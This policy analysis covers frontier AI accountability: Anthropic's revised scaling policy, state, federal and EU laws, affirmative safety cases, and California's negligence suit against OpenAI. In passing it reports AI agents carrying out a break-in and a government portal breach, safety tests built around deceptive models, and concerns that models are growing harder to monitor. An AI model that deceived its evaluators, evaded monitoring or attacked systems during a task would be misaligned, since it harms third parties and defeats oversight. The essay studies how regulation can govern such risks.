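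This uncertainty reduces the value of any legal reward. A company that built a risk programme in 2025 to earn Colorado's presumption never had the chance to use that presumption, and a company considering the same investment in another state has to allow for the possibility that the law may be repealed, blocked by a court or overridden by a federal statute. A programme that also helps the company win customers or avoid discrimination claims is a safer investment than one adopted only for the legal defence.

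## Proposals to hold developers of the most capable models to account

Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier developers, began writing their own safety frameworks before any law required them to. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI. A typical framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will have ready when a model acquires them. The company also decides whether a model has acquired a listed capability, and it can rewrite the framework.

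### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to imply that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The company kept its existing safeguards but moved some harder goals, such as protecting its models from theft by a hostile state, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised a risk report every three to six months and a public roadmap of non-binding goals.

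Anthropic (2026) explained that its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic also cited slow government action and safeguards that no company could implement alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

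Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because the admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The policy also had an escape clause for when a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, but they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will copy the retreat without copying the risk reports.

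Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, objects that Anthropic's policy had always focused on future catastrophes and neglected harm from existing systems.

Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, but it is also a strong argument against relying on company frameworks. If a developer cannot sustain a safety promise that its competitors have not made, it will probably drop the promise when keeping it is hardest, which may well be when the danger is greatest.

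In its March 2024 *AI Accountability Policy Report*, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, described a stronger system that would link disclosure, independent evaluation and consequences. Evaluators need disclosed information to check, and a regulator or court needs their findings to decide on consequences. Anthropic's risk reports provide disclosure, but the company decides what to redact and requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, and nobody outside the company can order it to act on the findings.

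### Publishing a framework and keeping to it

The mildest laws let developers write their own frameworks but make them publish the text and follow it. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has done this since January 2026. The law came a year after Governor Newsom vetoed a first attempt at regulation (KQED, *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*). Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, although it would have preferred federal rules. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The EU AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk".

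| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| To whom the developer accounts | The public and the state's emergency services office | The public and a new office in the financial regulator | The European Commission |
| Main evidence | Published framework, report on each new model, summaries of risks from internal use | Much the same | Model evaluations, risk assessments and documentation |
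| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it threatens life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum would be $600 million, or 11 days of revenue.

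SB 53 lets California's attorney general penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. It can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the enforceable document. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic meets its statutory duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so California cannot necessarily enforce a promise in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. A cautious lawyer would probably advise any developer to separate the two documents in the same way.

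Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that California's choices could matter well beyond the state. One of those choices is how closely officials check what developers tell them.

In the EU, developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, they are expected to write a safety framework and report to the Commission on each model with systemic risk. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an early use of the Commission's powers. After the incidents of summer 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

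Researchers and campaigners want the Commission to follow up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, they warn that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. This would add independent evaluation to a system that already has disclosure and large fines.

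### Outside evaluators and the power to block a model

Two federal proposals would require outside evaluation and let the government stop a dangerous model. Anthropic circulated one of them in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. The main bill already before Congress was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It was pending in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

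The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years to publish a framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit of their compliance. Developers that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion must also hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. An auditor who checked only compliance would not have objected when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, because the company would have been following its new policy, but an evaluator could have asked whether that policy was adequate.

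The evaluation would work like this:

1. At least every six months, the evaluator sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the evaluator how it will respond to the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the evaluator gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends Commerce the main findings and the opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

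Because Commerce receives the report directly, a developer could not withhold a bad result, as some New York employers apparently did with their bias audits. But the developer would still choose its evaluator. A licensed evaluator would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, although it could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved unsafe.

The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development or use for up to 45 days after making a preliminary determination that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a hearing. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, but could be renewed. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison.

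Anthropic's draft gives the government much less power, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Need a licence, which Commerce can revoke |
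| Time to report an imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can block a model | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it | The secretary of commerce |
| Role of the courts | Decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators | Review final orders for arbitrariness or illegality |
| Standards for frameworks and evaluators | Commerce cannot set them | Commerce sets minimum requirements |
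| State laws on frontier disclosure, evaluation and incidents | Overridden | Overridden |

Both texts define catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Neither evaluation would therefore cover how the ranking tool treats applicants with career breaks, the kind of existing harm Khlaaf wants policies to address.

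Critics of Anthropic's draft expect self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the easiest checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, also objected that the draft requires the court to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

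Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the company's draft bill by saying that it did not include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this defence and rejects it, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it would accept. Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

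The case for involving a judge is reasonable, because the federal ban on its tools gave Anthropic grounds to fear that officials might misuse a power to block models. But the FRONTIER Act limits that power with written findings, short time limits and court review of final orders. Those protections seem better suited to an emergency than a full court case before any order, especially if the evidence is technical and incomplete.

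The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the July text lets Commerce raise that threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a developer could build an equally dangerous model with less computing power and fall outside the Act.

Congress has since moved towards stronger rules. By 4 December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and there were two new proposals, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

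### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper of November 2026, would put federal staff inside the companies. It has three parts:

- **Hazard levels.** NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels of danger and the safeguards each one requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months.
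- **Resident examiners.** A federal team would work at each company developing the most advanced models, with full access to its facilities and models. The team would review safeguards during development and look only at national security, leaving content moderation and business decisions alone.
- **Penalties for concealment.** Companies that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents. Those that knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warnings could be liable for the resulting harm.

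The hazard levels are based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. These hazard levels would stop a developer from moving its own threshold when the safeguards became inconvenient. The examiners are modeled on bank and nuclear supervision. They would see tests as the company ran them, so they could notice a worrying result that did not appear in a published report.

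The developer would account to resident federal examiners, who would have better evidence than a visiting auditor. The consequences of their findings are much less clear. The liability provisions appear in the part on defence AI, and the paper does not specify whether an examiner could delay the release of a consumer model with inadequate safeguards. Without that power, an examiner who found a serious fault might have to persuade the company to act or seek help elsewhere in government.

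Biosafety levels also work partly because experts can usually identify the organism in a laboratory and know a good deal about how it spreads. But an AI model can gain abilities when someone connects it to new tools, so its hazard level could change after release, and the examiners would need to reassess it each time.

### Making the developer prove safety

Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, the government has to find that a model is dangerous. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) instead propose putting the burden of proof on the developer. Before developing or deploying a high-risk system, a developer would have to show that its activities stayed below the level a regulator had set as acceptable for each type of risk.

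They offer these thresholds as illustrations:

| Risk | Acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, other major threats to national security | 1 in 100,000 |
| Widespread increases in discrimination; misinformation that threatens security or democracy | 1 in 10,000 |
| Unprecedented concentration of power; unexpected economic shock | 1 in 1,000 |

The thresholds need a unit, because a limit of 1 in 100,000 could apply to each model, each developer or each year. If it applied to each model and the industry released 50 a year, the total risk could reach about 1 in 2,000 a year, or 1% over 20 years. The nuclear rule that Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent does specify a unit, since it requires designers to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

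A fixed threshold is also much stricter than the FRONTIER Act's standard, which requires safeguards good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model could pass the FRONTIER Act's test, but its 1% risk would be 1,000 times a fixed limit of 1 in 100,000.

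Developers could not demonstrate such low probabilities by testing alone. By the rule for clean random trials, they would need about 300,000 without a failure, and nobody can run hundreds of thousands of realistic trials of a catastrophe. Wasil and colleagues therefore want developers to combine several kinds of evidence:

- **Behaviour.** In one kind of experiment, a novice helps train a model by giving feedback, and an expert then checks whether the model learned the task or just learned to satisfy the novice.
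- **Internal reasoning.** Testers prepare models that give the same answers for different reasons, some of them deceptive. The developer has to pick out the deceptive ones by examining their internal workings.
- **Development.** The developer supplies mathematical guarantees about the training process, the code or the hardware.
- **Operations.** The developer shows that it protects its models from theft, has a sound safety culture and can respond to emergencies.

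Some of this evidence did not yet exist. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on models' internal workings had not produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case, and that formal guarantees for frontier systems were rare. A strict regulator might therefore have had to reject every sufficiently dangerous model. Supporters of the approach would consider that the correct result when nobody can show that a model is safe.

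Wasil and colleagues credit NIST with providing a common language through the AI RMF, but object that the framework is voluntary and sets no acceptable level of risk. They want a regulator to decide when a risk is unacceptable and work must stop. Their proposal is narrower than the AI RMF because it covers only advanced, high-risk systems.

Anthropic's old policy also reversed the burden of proof, in a limited way. Before a model reached one threshold for automating AI research, the company had committed to develop an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund explain that Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with a recommendation that all developers provide a "strong argument". In Congress, the MONITOR Act comes closest to reversing the burden of proof, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.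 Hashim and colleagues describe this as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's current approach.

### Objections to binding rules

Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the June draft that the FRONTIER Act came from, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). For the largest developers, cost is the easiest objection to answer. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used model access worth about $400,000, which is 0.004% of the $10 billion in spending that would subject a developer to the act's strictest rules. Continuous evaluation would cost far more, but even a hundred times that sum would be 0.4% of the threshold. Requiring full safety cases from small developers would be harder to justify.

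Weak measurement is a more serious problem. Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed its own biological threshold, and a regulator with the same tests would not be able to tell either. Better tests would help, but legislators also have to decide what happens while the evidence is unclear. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, the model stays in use unless the secretary finds an imminent risk, while affirmative safety requires the developer to wait. Making the developer wait would be excessive for a model whose worst likely failure is a bad summary, but it is reasonable for one that might help someone cause a pandemic.

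Regulators may also lack the expertise to judge the evidence. Licensed evaluators would let the government draw on outside specialists, and the FRONTIER Act provides for expert panels to advise on licences. But Commerce would still need staff who could recognise a poor evaluation, and frontier developers can pay such people much more than the government can. Fees on developers could fund higher government salaries.

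Resident examiners could grow too sympathetic to the company they work in, which is known as capture. Rotating examiners and limiting their later employment would help, as with auditors. Political influence is a separate danger, and secrecy makes it worse because outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply a standard fairly if they cannot read it. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

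Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, joined other organisations in asking Senate leaders for government-set standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They argue that technology companies cannot be allowed to set their own safety rules. Opponents worry that such rules would slow innovation, and a strict licensing law would surely delay some useful models. But Anthropic gave up its pause commitment partly because it did not want to slow down alone. A common rule would reduce that problem by delaying its competitors too, although developers outside the law's reach could still gain ground.

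### Liability and California's suit against OpenAI

Courts can also hold developers to account, even if no regulator has defined what a safe model is. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

What California must prove depends on which legal claims the court allows, but the allegation resembles negligence. On that theory, the state would have to establish four things:

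1. **Duty.** OpenAI owed reasonable care to outsiders whom its agents might harm.
2. **Breach.** A reasonable developer would have contained or monitored the agents better. The federal practices on AI incidents appeared only in October, so the state would need evidence of what careful developers already did in July.
3. **Causation.** Better safeguards would probably have prevented the attack, and an attack of this kind was foreseeable.
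4. **Harm.** The break-in caused damage that the law recognises.

California may have difficulty proving foreseeability. OpenAI did not discover the June breach of Australia's Medicare portal until mid-August, so the state cannot use that incident to show what the company knew in July. It could argue that proper monitoring would have revealed the breach in time. Internal warnings or earlier test results would be stronger evidence, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand them over.

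In a lawsuit, the developer must answer to a court, which can compel evidence and order remedies. A developer that expects to pay for any harm it causes also has a reason to find precautions that no regulator has thought of. But this incentive weakens for the largest disasters. If a company worth $500 billion caused $1 trillion in damage, it could pay at most half, so the threat of liability would not make it take the full risk into account.

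Lawsuits also take years, and companies often settle. A settlement could compensate for the break-in and change OpenAI's practices, but no court would have decided what reasonable care requires of a developer that runs 1,200 agents at once.
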